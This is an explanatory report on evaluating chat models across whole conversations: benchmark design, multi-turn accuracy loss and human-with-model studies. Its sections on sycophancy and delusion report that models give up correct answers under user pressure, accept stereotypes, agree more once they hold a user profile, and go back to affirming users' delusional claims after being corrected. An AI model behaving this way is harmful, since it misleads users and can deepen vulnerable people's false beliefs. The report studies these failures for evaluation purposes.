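# Conversational AI and Dynamic Evaluation: Testing Whole Dialogues and Their Psychological Effects

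## Chat systems, benchmarks and what dynamic evaluation means

Conversational AI is software that exchanges written or spoken messages with a person in ordinary language. Most current systems run on a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. Developers, researchers and government institutes test these models mostly by sending a prompt, collecting one reply and scoring it. But people who use the models write many messages in a row, react to the replies and return the next day, sometimes with changed opinions, moods or habits. Dynamic evaluation is a family of tests designed to capture more of this. All of these tests raise the question of when a score for a model's behaviour is evidence of its effect on a person.

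### The parts of a chat product

A language model on its own keeps nothing between requests. The software around it makes the conversation seem continuous by sending the model a single long text at each turn (one user message and the model's reply). This text usually opens with a system prompt, which contains instructions from the company that runs the product. The instructions set the model's role, tone and limits, and are normally invisible to the user. The conversation history (all earlier messages and replies) comes next, followed by the new message. By the twentieth turn, the model's input includes nineteen of its own replies, which influence the next one. When the history grows too long for the model, the software cuts or summarises the older part.

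Many products add memory across sessions. The software stores notes about the user, or searches past conversations, and inserts what seems relevant into the new conversation, so two people who type the same question may get different answers. Safety filters are separate programs that check the user's message, the reply or both, and can block or replace a reply. The design of the screen or voice interface also affects how replies come across and how easy it is to continue or stop.

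Developers can also reach many models through an API, which connects other programs to the model without the consumer app's interface and added safeguards. A test through the API therefore covers only part of what a user of the app encounters. *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (Lee, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes the language model from the system people interact with, which also includes a user interface and the logic that builds each prompt. The amount of earlier interaction included in the prompt, the randomness of the model's output and the number of suggestions shown at once can each change the course of an interaction.

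### How a static benchmark produces a score

A static benchmark is a fixed set of prompts that the model answers once each, with the evaluator scoring each answer separately. *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines it by three components: the prompts, the expected outputs and a function that scores the model's outputs against the expected ones.

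MMLU, introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), has 14,079 multiple-choice test questions across 57 subjects. One question is "Before Nixon resigned how many believed he should be removed from office?", with the options 79%, 98%, 33% and 57%. The evaluator sends the question and options to the model and compares the chosen letter with the answer key. A match counts as 1 and anything else as 0, and the score is the average over all questions. Blind guessing among four options yields about 25%. The evaluator can either let the model write out an answer, which depends on the settings for generating text, or read the probabilities that the model assigns to the options. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models, Agentic AI* (2026) notes that only the probability method is deterministic.

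A letter of advice or a consoling message has no answer key, so evaluators often use an automated judge, a language model that scores replies or conversations against written criteria. The judge instructions in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) are typical. The judge receives a text and the definition of one quality, and must return a whole number from 1 to 5, a justification of at most 30 words and a supporting excerpt of at most 20 words. *SafeTuneBed* (2025) describes a similar procedure for MT-Bench, a set of conversational prompts. The judge rates each reply from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, relevance and coherence, and the evaluator averages the ratings, so the final score summarizes a model's opinions even though it looks like an exam mark.

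### Three meanings of "dynamic"

Researchers call a test "dynamic" for at least three different reasons, and a test can qualify for one of them without the others.

In benchmark research, "dynamic" usually means that the questions change. Public test questions end up in training data, which researchers call contamination, so a model may be recalling an answer rather than working it out. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) describes work by Deng and colleagues, who hid answer options from MMLU items and found that GPT-4 could supply the missing option word for word 57% of the time. One remedy is to keep replacing the questions. *LiveBench* (2024) draws on recent sources and scores against objective answers without a judge model; according to *Position* (2026), its maintainers replace about a sixth of the questions each month. Other benchmarks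 put new numbers into templates or have a language model rewrite old items. Changing the questions can also change how models rank. When *LLMEval-Fair* (2025) compared model rankings from its unpublished question bank with those from two public tests, the rank correlations were only about 0.65 to 0.72, where 1 would mean the same order. Even with new questions, however, the model gives one reply to each, and that reply does not affect the next question.

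"Dynamic" can also mean that the next message to the model depends on what the model has just written. That message may come from a person or from a simulated user, which is a language model instructed to play a person. A test can have several turns without being dynamic in this sense. MT-Bench has two, but the second question was written in advance. *LLM-as-an-Interviewer* (Kim, Suk and colleagues, 2024) shows how this can fail. One item asks for four headlines and then for a revision of the second. A small mathematics model answered the first request with irrelevant computer code, so the follow-up referred to a headline that did not exist. A fixed-history test has the same limit because it gives the model a prewritten conversation, however long, and scores only the next reply.

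In the third meaning, the evaluator measures the users, for instance before and after a conversation or over several weeks of use. Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems*, count an evaluation as interactive if it tracks an exchange over many turns, measures how the exchange affects users over time, or does both. They distinguish psychological impact (a change in perceptions, attitudes, beliefs or feelings) from behavioural impact (a change in what people do during and after the interaction). This report uses "psychological effect" more broadly, for a change in belief, feeling, relationship or behaviour. Examples include becoming more certain of a false claim and starting to confide in an app instead of a friend. Manipulative wording in a reply does not by itself count as an effect because, as Ibrahim and colleagues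 point out, finding such wording does not tell us whether it influenced the user's decision.

Here, dynamic evaluation means a test in which later messages depend on the model's earlier replies, or one that measures change in the user. The term does not include static benchmarks whose questions are refreshed.

### An interview between two models

Kim and colleagues combined changing questions with a responsive conversation. In their method one language model interviews another:

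1. The interviewer rewrites a benchmark question. In a mathematics problem it replaces a number with an unknown, so that a recipe needing 1.5 cups of flour becomes one needing y cups.
2. The target model, meaning the model under test, answers. The interviewer compares the answer with a reference solution and classifies any error as a gap in concepts, a misreading or a slip in calculation.
3. After a wrong answer the interviewer gives a hint, under instructions not to reveal the solution, and the target model tries again.
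4. The interviewer then asks a follow-up question. After a correct solution it asks about the reasoning; after a failure it probes for the source of the misunderstanding.

The evaluator gets a score for each attempt instead of a single overall score. The table shows the share of correct answers on 500 problems from MATH, a set of competition-style mathematics questions, with GPT-4o as interviewer. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are of historical interest only.

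| Target model | Original question, one reply | Rewritten question, first attempt | After one hint | After two hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.553 | 0.444 | 0.566 | 0.636 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.454 | 0.303 | 0.429 | 0.483 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.398 | 0.254 | 0.436 | 0.552 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.222 | 0.128 | 0.217 | 0.300 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.162 | 0.082 | 0.236 | 0.346 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 0.140 | 0.088 | 0.222 | 0.348 |

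The models' ranking changes between the first attempt and the last. Qwen2.5-Math scored higher than Llama-3.1-70B on the first attempt but lower once both had received a hint. DeepSeek-Math started behind Llama-3.1-8B and finished ahead. The scores in the right-hand columns are useful for choosing a model for work that involves correction, but a single-reply test does not produce them.

To check the rewriting step, Kim and colleagues deliberately trained the model OLMoE on the MATH test questions. It scored 0.84 on the original wording and 0.08 on the rewritten questions. A version trained only on the ordinary training set scored 0.10 and 0.05. The rewriting removed most of the benefit of memorisation, but the second model's score also halved, which suggests that the rewritten questions were harder. Chen and colleagues warn that unless difficulty stays constant, a drop in score could come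 from either the loss of memorised answers or harder questions.

The interviewer is another source of error. Human checkers judged GPT-4o's feedback correct in 85.8% of cases, compared with 58.1% for the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Typical faults were criticising correct steps, repeating the same hint and treating the reference solution as the only valid one. The interview was somewhat fairer than judging a single reply, where longer answers tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.371). This link weakened as the interview went on. An interview round cost about 7 cents, compared with 1 cent for a single judgement and $2.44 for a human evaluator.

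The method resembles an oral exam in which the examiner already knows the solution, whereas ordinary users of a chat product mostly do not. It also involves no human participant whose beliefs or feelings could change.

### Scoring an answer and scoring a trajectory

Xuan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science*, put the difference between the two kinds of test formally. They write an evaluation as a mapping

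E: X → Y

where X is the evidence that the evaluator accepts, Y is the set of possible judgements (a score, a ranking, a pass or fail) and E is the procedure that leads from one to the other. In a response-centred test, X contains final answers, and E can simply check each answer against a key or a set of criteria. In an interactive test, X contains trajectories. For a chat system a trajectory is the sequence of turns in a conversation; for systems that use tools it also includes actions and their results. E must then specify which properties of the sequence count, such as whether the system recovered from an error or what risks it created on the way.

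Their definition of interaction requires that the system operate in a loop with something outside itself, that what it meets next depend at least partly on what it did before, and that this dependence matter for the judgement. A scripted dialogue of any length therefore doesn't count as interaction, though a brief task with one tool call can.

Suppose a model endorses a user's false belief in the third turn and corrects it in the ninth. An evaluator who sees only the last reply will give it full marks. An evaluator who sees the whole trajectory can also record that the error stood for six turns and whether the user or the model put it right. Evaluations that record trajectories do not always use them this way. *AJ-Bench* (2026) gives the judge an entire trajectory but requires only a true-or-false verdict on whether the system completed its task. Xuan and colleagues similarly found that many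 of the benchmarks they mapped collect trajectories, but that most of the scoring concerns final success.

Proponents of dynamic evaluation would keep static tests, which take few resources to repeat and are easy to compare. Interactive tests take more resources, and small differences in the set-up can change the course of a conversation. A report of the score therefore has to state the memory, tools and simulated user as well as the model's name, because they all affect the result.

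### Earlier attempts to score whole conversations

The problem is older than language models. In 1997 Walker, Litman and colleagues, in *PARADISE*, proposed a score for spoken dialogue systems such as telephone train timetables. They measured task success by whether the caller and the system had exchanged the right details (departure city, arrival city, time of day, train time), corrected for agreement by chance. This gives a coefficient κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance level. From success they subtracted costs, for example the number of utterances spent on repairing misunderstandings:

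Performance = α·N(κ) − Σ wᵢ·N(cᵢ)

Each cᵢ is a cost, and N puts all the quantities on a common scale. The weights α and wᵢ come from a regression on users' satisfaction ratings, so users in effect determine how much a repair matters. In Walker and colleagues' invented example data, repairs weighed about twice as much as success, and a quick system with more errors scored higher than a careful one that confirmed every detail. Researchers later applied the method to three real systems. *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019) reports that it could predict ratings but could not distinguish between groups of users. *Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2021) reports that it now serves mainly as a reference point for newer methods. Its lasting contribution was to base a dialogue's score on what users reported.

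Casual chat has no set task, such as looking up a timetable, on which to score a bot. In *Approximating Interactive Human Evaluation with Self-Play for Open-Domain Dialog Systems*, Ghandeharioun, Shen and colleagues (2019) showed why testing single replies to a fixed history is not enough. "I'm sorry" is a sensible reply to an insult, but in live chat the same bot kept apologising whatever the user wrote. They had each bot talk to itself for 100 conversations of ten turns and measured sentiment, similarity of meaning and signs of engagement over the course of each conversation. They then fitted a formula to people's ratings of all but one bot and used it to predict the ratings of the remaining bot. The predictions correlated with the actual ratings at above 0.7, while earlier automatic measures had stayed below 0.5. The comparison covered only a dozen closely related bots, but it showed that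 machine-generated conversations could replace some human ratings, provided that people had supplied other ratings for calibration.

Lee and colleagues brought people back into the test. Besides scoring outputs, their framework, HALIE, covers the process of the interaction, the user's own view of it, and preferences such as enjoyment. They collected 1,015 records of people working with four language models on five tasks. In one task, crowd workers answered MMLU questions, including the Nixon item, with a model they could query in their own words. The model that was least accurate on its own was the best assistant for nutrition questions, although such reversals were in the minority. In another task, people solving crosswords rated one model as clearly more helpful than the rest, but it significantly improved their accuracy on only one of five puzzles, and people did worse with its help on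 another. Lee and colleagues suspect that users mistook fluent, confident misinformation for help. Satisfaction ratings like those PARADISE relied on would not have revealed this, because they measure users' opinions of a system rather than its effect on their answers.

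## What tests of single replies miss

According to Ibrahim and colleagues, static benchmarks fall short because most evaluators score isolated replies, treat all users as alike, and examine the model's text without measuring its effect on the reader. Experiments have since shown that many models behave differently over several turns or when they have information about the user, but few of those experiments measure effects on the user.

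### The three shortfalls

Interaction harm builds up through repeated exchanges and may not be visible in any single reply. Ibrahim and colleagues describe several ways it can develop. Small effects can add up, as when a manager who consults a model about every job applicant reads slightly biased assessments for months. Sympathetic replies that are harmless once can lead to unhealthy attachment over time. Some behaviours, such as professing human-like desires, may appear only after a few turns, so a test that stops at the first reply would miss them. Their main example is a hypothetical student who talks to an AI companion every day and gradually comes to depend on it. Every reply would pass a standard safety test, so an evaluator who checked them one at a time could not detect the dependence.

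The assumption that all users are alike comes from how researchers build test sets. Researchers or paid crowd workers write the prompts, and the model usually gets no information about who is asking. Real users differ in expertise, language and state of mind, and models adapt their replies to what they can infer about the user. Ibrahim and colleagues cite experiments in which models refused dangerous requests more or less often depending on the user's apparent identity, and others in which models showed more toxicity towards African American English than towards Standard American English. An average score on standard prompts can stay the same while one group of users gets much worse replies than another.

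The remaining shortfall concerns construct validity, or whether a test measures what it claims to measure. A static test can be valid for toxic or illegal content, because the evaluator only needs to classify the text. But emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy attachment to or dependence on a chat system, is a state of the user. As with manipulative wording, the number of affectionate phrases in a model's replies does not show their effect, such as whether they lead anyone to put off seeking professional help. Tests of ability have a similar problem. In a trial of medical advice, people using a model did far worse than the model on its own. Even a 50-turn test does not measure effects on users if it scores only the model's text.

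### Three principles for designing a better test

Ibrahim and colleagues propose that evaluators start from a realistic scenario, including what the user wants and how they work with the model. The user may intend to hurt others, come to harm themselves, or harm someone unintentionally, for example by trusting a biased judgement about a job applicant. Their use of the model can range from delegating a whole task to chatting without any particular aim.

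They also ask evaluators to set out the causal chain they suspect and to measure its later links. For emotional reliance, the chain might start with a developer training a model to be warm and the model offering sympathy at every turn. The user might then come to regard it as the best listener available, talk to it for longer, and postpone seeing a therapist. Evaluators can use questionnaires to measure the change in attitude and usage records to measure the longer conversations, but they need to follow up with the user after the conversation to learn about the delay in seeing a therapist.

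Their last principle is to choose the form of human participation to suit the question. Logs of real conversations are the most realistic source, but they are hard to obtain and rarely establish causes. Controlled studies can, but they cost more and take place in artificial conditions. Simulated users let evaluators try scenarios that would be unethical with real people, but someone still has to check the results against human data.

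### The same task in one message and in several

The best-known evidence that conversation changes a model's performance comes from a study unrelated to emotions, *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split each of 600 instructions from existing benchmarks into a general request followed by pieces that each add a detail. One of the originals is a school mathematics problem: Jay can build 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, so how long will he need to reach 60? In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then gives the rate, the target and the melting in separate messages. The correct answer is five hours, because Jay loses 8 snowballs an hour and gains 12 overall. A model that answers before it receives the detail about melting will calculate three hours.

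GPT-4o-mini, a small model, played the user. It had the whole instruction, chose which piece to reveal next and worded it to fit the conversation. Whenever the target model proposed a full answer, the software extracted and scored it. The conversation ended with a correct answer or when no pieces remained, so the target model had several attempts, compared with one in the single-message condition. As a control, Laban and colleagues also sent all the pieces together as a bulleted list. They tested 15 models on six kinds of task and ran each combination of model, instruction and condition ten times, for a total of more than 200,000 conversations. The results for GPT-4.1, on a scale from 0 to 100, are typical.

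| Task | Original instruction | All pieces in one message | At most one piece per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Calls to software tools | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Captions for data tables | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| School mathematics | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Summaries with citations | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

Performance fell by an average of 39% across models and tasks when the instruction arrived in pieces. When the models received the same pieces together as a bulleted list, they kept 95.1% of their original performance, so the rewording explains little of the loss.

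Laban and colleagues used the repeated runs to separate lost ability from lost reliability. If S is the set of scores from ten runs of one instruction, then

aptitude A = P₉₀(S)

unreliability U = P₉₀(S) − P₁₀(S)

where P₉₀ and P₁₀ are the 90th and 10th percentiles. Aptitude is roughly what the model achieves on a good run, and unreliability is the distance between good and bad runs. Suppose that a model solves a problem in all ten runs when it has the whole instruction, and in six out of ten when it gets the pieces. Its average falls from 100 to 60. Its aptitude stays at 100, while its unreliability rises from 0 to 100.

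Splitting the instructions lowered aptitude by 16% on average and raised unreliability by 112%. Good and bad runs of the same split instruction differed by about 50 points. Aptitude changed much less than unreliability partly because of how the two are defined. On tasks with only right and wrong answers, about two successes in ten runs are enough for full aptitude, so a model has to fail nearly every time before its aptitude score falls. But under any definition, one user may get a correct answer and another a wrong one after supplying the same information.

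The transcripts suggest several causes. Models proposed complete answers too early and filled the gaps with assumptions. They built on their own wrong attempts, gave too much weight to the first and last messages, and wrote long replies that added more assumptions. The two reasoning models in the test, which work through a problem before replying, did no better than the others. When the simulated user repeated all the details at the end, GPT-4o's score on four of the tasks rose from 59.1 to 76.6, still well below the 93.0 it reached with the original instructions.

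Scores did not fall when Laban and colleagues had two models translate a document that arrived two sentences at a time, presumably because new sentences do not alter the translation of earlier ones. In the main tasks, each new detail could change the whole answer. People asking for advice about a marriage or an illness also tend to reveal their circumstances gradually, but the experiment did not include advice, creative writing or any language other than English. Because the simulated user never gave up or misunderstood and always supplied everything the model needed, Laban and colleagues think their figures probably underestimate the loss, although they concede that revealing one detail per turn may be unrealistically hard on the models. In a smaller experiment with two models, splitting an instruction into just two pieces was enough to cause the loss.

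All 15 models date from 2025 or earlier, and the 39% figure does not describe current products. But Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, write that even frontier models still show the gap. They narrowed it by training a model to give the same answers when information arrives in pieces over a conversation as it gives when it sees everything at once. Small models trained this way reached 92% to 100% of their single-message performance. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, dispute that unreliability explains the loss. They argue that the models retain their ability but misjudge what the user intends, and a method aimed at that mismatch significantly reduced the loss. On either account, the loss is specific to particular models and can be corrected, but a developer who looks only at single-message scores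 has no reason to correct it.

### Giving way to a user who disagrees

Sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests, is more relevant to psychological effects. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (Hong, Byun and colleagues, 2025) introduced SYCON-Bench to measure how long a model resists pressure from the user. It contains 500 conversations of five turns each. In 100 of them, the model has to defend an assigned side in a debate. Another 200 begin with a question that assumes a stereotype, and the other 200 with a question that rests on a false premise. In the debates, the user repeats the same sentence of disagreement four times. In the other conversations, the user appeals to personal experience, other people's opinions or supposed evidence.

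GPT-4o, as an automated judge, labels each reply by whether the model has kept to the expected position. *Turn of flip* is the turn at which the model first departs from that position, averaged over conversations. *Number of flip* is the average number of times the label changes from one turn to the next. A higher turn of flip and a lower number of flip are better. If a model holds its position for two turns, gives way, recovers and gives way again, it first flips at turn three and changes sides three times. Some of the published averages for turn of flip are below 1, so a model that fails in its first reply apparently scores 0.

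| Model | Debate, turn of flip | Debate, number of flips | Stereotypes, turn of flip | False premises, turn of flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 4.97 | 0.01 | 2.31 | 2.98 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 4.90 | 0.02 | 1.32 | 2.35 |
| GPT-4o | 4.67 | 0.08 | 1.23 | 2.92 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.47 | 0.25 | 2.73 | 2.92 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.83 | 2.63 | 0.72 | 1.93 |

The larger Qwen model rarely abandoned its side in a debate but soon accepted stereotypes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was weaker than the other large models in debate but the strongest of these five on stereotypes. A single sycophancy score would hide such differences. Several models also often failed within the first few replies on stereotypes, as the low figures in that column show, so a static test or a single follow-up question could have revealed the problem. The scores also depend on the system prompt. Telling the model to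 reason as a third person called Andrew delayed the first change of position in debates by up to 63.8%.

SYCON-Bench has several turns but is not dynamic in the sense used here, because Hong and colleagues fixed the form of the user's pressure in advance. *FIGS* (2026) makes the more basic objection that the user never offers a valid reason to reconsider, so the test counts any change of position as a failure. A model that ignored good arguments would score perfectly. The judge also labels each reply separately, so it can miss a model that gradually moves towards the user without changing sides. *SPINE* (2026) avoids a fixed script by generating each challenge in response to the model's last reply, for up to 25 turns.

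It is unclear how many turns a multi-turn test needs. *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist* (Illingworth, 2026) describes a report by UNESCO and University College London in which 15 models abandoned a significant share of their correct answers about climate change under pressure, mostly at the first objection. Two turns would be enough to detect failures like these, but detecting gradual accommodation requires a longer test.

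### What the model knows about the user

Pressure is only one way a conversation can make a model more agreeable. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, examined whether ordinary use has the same effect. For two weeks, 38 students at American colleges sent their everyday queries, an average of 90 each, to a chatbot running GPT 4.1 Mini, which kept each person's messages in one continuous conversation.

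Jain and colleagues then gave this material to five models along with requests for personal advice. An automated judge checked whether each reply acknowledged any wrongdoing by the person asking. The researchers compared replies without context to replies that followed the participant's real conversation, a short profile of the participant (like the notes a memory feature stores), or an artificial conversation unrelated to the participant.

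The profile had the largest effect on three of the models, raising excessive agreement by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% in GPT 4.1 Mini. In Llama 4 Scout, it rose by 25% after real conversations but did not change significantly with a profile. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change with either. The artificial conversation alone raised agreement by 15% in Llama 4 Scout and 9% in Gemini 2.5 Pro, which suggests that part of the effect comes from having a long context, whoever wrote it.

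In a second task, on political explanations, the participants themselves rated on a four-point scale how far an explanation reflected their own views. With context, ratings rose by about 0.25 to 0.5 points when the model had correctly inferred the person's politics, but not otherwise. GPT 4.1 Mini's inferences were roughly accurate for 71% of participants, and Claude Sonnet 4's for 45%.

These results support the complaint about the universal user, since the models gave different advice on the same question depending on what they knew about the person. However, the histories contained GPT 4.1 Mini's replies, so the other models were continuing conversations they had not taken part in. Jain and colleagues also scored only the next reply, as in a fixed-history test, and did not measure whether flattering advice changed what anyone believed or did.

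### Delusional claims in isolation and in conversation

The possible consequences are more serious when the user is losing touch with reality. According to *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (2026), the delusions reported in connection with chatbots often involve messianic revelations, a conviction that the AI is sentient, or an intense romance with it. The delusion can be about the same chatbot the user expresses it to.

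Luthra (2026), in *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them*, compared how models respond to delusional claims within a conversation and in isolation. Simulated users developed delusional ideas over several turns with Claude Haiku 5.5, DeepSeek V4-Flash and a Qwen model. The models went along with claims that they criticised correctly outside the conversation, so they would have passed a static test that presented the same claims one by one.

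Luthra also tried to interrupt the agreement. In one intervention, Luthra told the model at the fourth turn to be honest. In another, Luthra told it that its replies had made the user more confident, and in a third, asked it to assess its own conduct. The models openly disagreed with the user after each intervention, but when the simulated user resumed the earlier line, they returned to affirming the claims within a few turns. Neither removing the emotional content nor stating the user's professional seniority made a clear difference. Luthra favors the explanation that the model's own earlier endorsements, which remain in its input, outweigh a brief correction, but the experiments did not test this. Luthra ran most of the interventions on Haiku 5.5 alone, with small samples, so they are better evidence that the pattern exists than of how often it occurs.

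Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) write in *Lost in Delusion* that earlier research on the safety of language models in mental health mostly evaluated general therapeutic quality or crisis detection in a single turn. A model could do well at detecting a crisis in one message and still endorse a delusion later in the conversation.

Longer conversations do not always make a model less safe. In a study with a simulated delusional user, described by 404 Media, the models with better safety scores became more cautious as the conversation went on. Testing only an early reply would make a safe model look less safe than it is, and could make an unsafe one look safer.

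### From a failure rate per reply to a failure rate per conversation

Suppose that a test finds failures in 2% of a model's replies. For a user who receives many replies, the more useful figure is the chance of at least one failure. If failures are independent, each with probability p, the chance over n replies is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each reply has an independent 2% chance of failing, a conversation with 50 replies has a 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%, chance of containing at least one failure. A failure rate that looks low on a benchmark would therefore affect most conversations of that length.

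The calculation shows how quickly small risks accumulate, but its assumption is wrong for chat systems. The model receives its own earlier replies as part of its input, so a failure can make the next one more likely, and a refusal can have the opposite effect. The accurate expression is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

where pₜ is the chance of failure at turn t when all earlier replies were sound. A single-reply test estimates only p₁. The other values depend on the model and on how the user behaves. Three invented patterns, each consistent with a 2% result on a test, lead to very different conversations.

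| Pattern over 50 replies | Chance of at least one failure | Average failures per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Always 2%, independent | 64% | 1.0 |
| 0.5% after a sound reply, 75.5% after a failure (2% overall) | 23% | 1.0 |
| 2% at first, rising by 0.1 percentage points each turn | 90% | 2.2 |

In the middle row, failures come in runs. Fewer users encounter a failure, but those who do encounter about four on average. If each failure endorses a false belief, four in one conversation might do more harm than four spread across different users, though only a study of people could establish that.

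Real models show several patterns. Luthra's transcripts resemble the middle row, and risk rose over successive turns in SIM-VAIL, a test that uses simulated users. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study of seven models in which a user kept restating the same falsehood. The models affirmed it in 0.08% to 12.3% of their replies. If failures were independent, about 4% of 50-reply conversations would contain at least one affirmation at the lowest rate, and about 99.9% would at the highest. But some of the models alternated unpredictably between accepting and rejecting the claim, which an average rate cannot describe. An evaluator has to run whole conversations to find the rate per conversation.

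### What static tests do well

Some outputs are harmful whatever came before them, such as working instructions for a weapon or someone's private data. Ibrahim and colleagues accept that static tests identify toxic or illegal content effectively. An evaluator can send thousands of varied prompts with the resources needed for far fewer conversations, and is therefore more likely to find rare failures. But a static test can miss a model that releases the same content only after long persuasion, so a good result applies only to the prompts tested.

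Static tests are also easier to repeat. When Laban and colleagues gave GPT-4o complete instructions and reduced the randomness in its output to the minimum, the gap between good and bad runs shrank to 2.8 points. When they split the instructions across a conversation, the gap remained at around 30 points, even after they reduced the simulated user's randomness too, because a one-word difference early on can change the rest of the conversation. Evaluators therefore need many more runs to get equally precise scores from conversations.

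Every model in a static test answers the same questions, which makes the scores easy to compare. In a dynamic test, a model that asks for clarification receives different messages from one that guesses, so part of the difference in scores may come from the simulated user. In *Machine Psychometrics*, Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026) criticise static tests as a guide to behaviour in long interactions, but say that shared benchmarks let researchers track progress and reproduce results. They would keep these benchmarks and add behavioural profiles.

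Experiments on conversation need static tests as a control. Laban and colleagues could attribute the loss to the conversation only because the same models succeeded when given all the pieces in one message, and Luthra could rule out ignorance only by presenting the claims in isolation. Static tests can also build on research with people. If an experiment links a pattern of wording to a harm, evaluators can search single replies for that wording at low cost, as Ibrahim and colleagues suggest.

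## Testing people and models together on the same questions

Laban and colleagues showed that models lose accuracy when an instruction arrives in pieces, but they used a language model to play the user. To find out how well people do with a model, researchers can give the same questions to people alone, to the model alone, and to people using the model. Because the questions stay the same, any difference in the scores comes from who answers them and how.

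### What the three conditions measure

Suppose that people alone answer a share h of the questions correctly, the model alone answers a share m, and people and model together answer a share t. Two differences are of interest:

gain for the user = t − h

gap to the model = t − m

The gain, which is people's score with the model minus their score alone, measures whether the model helps them. The gap between the model's score alone and people's score with it measures how far a benchmark score overstates or understates what people achieve with the model. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) found that people alone answered 41% of a set of high-school mathematics questions correctly, GPT-4o alone 85%, and people using GPT-4o 70%. The model raised people's score by 29 points, but they still scored 15 points below the model alone. If the study had left out either the people-alone or the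 model-alone condition, it could have reported only one of these differences.

Answering a question once may influence how a person answers it again. Researchers therefore either compare different people on each question, or ask the same person before and after consulting the model and accept this influence. ChatBench includes both designs.

### How ChatBench turned a benchmark into conversations

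Chang and colleagues took 396 questions from five MMLU subjects, leaving out any with known errors. In the main study, 650 paid online workers each answered three questions alone and then nine with an unnamed chatbot, which ran either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. The software assigned the subject, questions and model at random. In the *answer-first* condition, people gave their own answer to each of the nine questions before consulting the chatbot. In the *direct-to-AI* condition, they could use the chatbot immediately, as most people presumably would at home.

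The workers could write whatever they liked to the chatbot, but they had to send at least one message per question and could not copy and paste the text. They earned a fixed $5 plus 10 cents for each correct answer. The published dataset contains 7,336 conversations, including some from two pilot studies, but the results below come only from the main study.

Chang and colleagues scored the models alone in two ways. Letter-only scoring, which several public leaderboards use, requires the model to reply with only A, B, C or D. For free-text scoring, they sent the question and options without instructions, let the model reply at any length, and had GPT-4o extract the answer. They collected 50 answers per question with each method. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with the direct-to-AI condition in the last column.

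| Model and subject | People alone | Model alone, letter only | Model alone, free text | People with model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, elementary mathematics | 78 | 74 | 99 | 92 |
| GPT-4o, high-school mathematics | 41 | 49 | 85 | 70 |
| GPT-4o, college mathematics | 28 | 44 | 73 | 52 |
| GPT-4o, conceptual physics | 55 | 96 | 97 | 84 |
| GPT-4o, moral scenarios | 73 | 80 | 72 | 79 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, elementary mathematics | 81 | 43 | 88 | 86 |
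| Llama-3.1-8B, high-school mathematics | 45 | 30 | 64 | 62 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, college mathematics | 40 | 30 | 41 | 46 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, conceptual physics | 46 | 57 | 62 | 67 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, moral scenarios | 79 | 31 | 49 | 72 |

Letter-only scores, the usual measure, differed from joint accuracy by 21 percentage points on average, and free-text scores differed by 10. About half of the letter-only error therefore has little to do with users, and probably arises because a model restricted to one letter cannot work through a problem before answering. The remaining 10 points are a better estimate of the difference people make.

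With GPT-4o, people scored below the model's free-text result in every subject except moral scenarios. With Llama, their mathematics scores were close to the model's own, and on moral scenarios they scored 72%, compared with 49% for the model alone and 79% for people without help. As a result, the average difference between the two models shrank from 25 points in free-text scoring to 9 in the direct-to-AI condition and 5 in the answer-first condition. A company deciding whether a small model that runs on a phone is good enough could reach different conclusions depending on which figure it used.

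Model-alone scores also predicted joint accuracy poorly on individual questions. Free-text accuracy correlated with joint accuracy at 0.45 in the direct-to-AI condition and 0.46 in the answer-first condition. If the joint answers had followed the same pattern as the free-text ones, the correlation would have been between 0.88 and 0.94, so chance variation explains little of the shortfall. The model's accuracy predicted users' gains even less well, with correlations of 0.26 and 0.27. A formula that combined the accuracy of people working alone with that of the model working alone reached only 0.63 and 0.55.

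### Why the joint answers differed

Chang and colleagues had GPT-4o classify the conversations. Only 34% followed the sequence that a benchmark score assumes, in which the user repeats the question almost exactly, receives an answer and submits it. The ban on copying and pasting must have lowered this figure. Chang and colleagues defend the ban by arguing that people with a question of their own usually have no text to paste.

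They then looked at questions that a model always answered correctly on its own but that people using it got wrong. GPT-4o gave the correct answer in 36% of more than 300 such conversations, no clear answer in 43% and a wrong one in 21%, so users ignoring good advice cannot explain most of the errors. Most users had not reproduced the question, and many had asked a related but vaguer one, for instance by leaving out a quantity needed for the calculation.

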